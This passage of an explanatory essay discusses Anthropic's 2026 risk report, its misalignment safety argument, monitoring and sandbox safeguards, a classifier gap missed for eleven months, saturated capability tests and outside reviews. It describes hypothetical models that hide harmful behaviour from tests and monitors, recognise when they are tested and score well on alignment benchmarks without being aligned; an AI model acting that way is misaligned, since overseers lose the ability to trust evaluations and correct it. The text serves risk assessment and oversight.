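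The argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them hide harmful behaviour from tests and monitors. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and has gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases this second claim on experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately tried to produce misaligned ones, an analysis of the training process and an assessment of the models' behaviour. Other claims concern monitoring, restricted computing environments and reviews of code changes, which would provide protection if a model were misaligned. Anthropic considers these measures likely to work against some forms of misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to work against the general, unnoticed form.

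The claim about covert capabilities supports several of the others. If it is false, the behavioural assessment and the monitoring could fail together, as the camera network and the radar do in heavy rain. Anthropic lists stronger covert capabilities and more frequent recognition of tests among the limitations of its argument. The later findings about Mythos 5.2 make test recognition a more pressing issue for Anthropic's next report.

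Conclusions about the risks of large general-purpose models are ratings such as "low", whereas a safety case for a car can set a limit of one late reaction in 1,000 encounters. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on alignment benchmarks only because it was trained to do so.

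*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, notes that Anthropic's misalignment risk rating rose from "very low" to "low" between February and August. The company also disclosed that its safety classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. A safety argument that relied on those filters would have been partly wrong throughout that time, even if every test of the model itself was accurate.

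The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated. When a model completes nearly every task, its score no longer shows whether it is slightly or far above the level the tests were meant to detect. METR had extensive access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low. But METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

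Outside review of the misalignment argument was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers with that access can judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence but cannot check the evidence itself. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or remove passages. It removed none, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.
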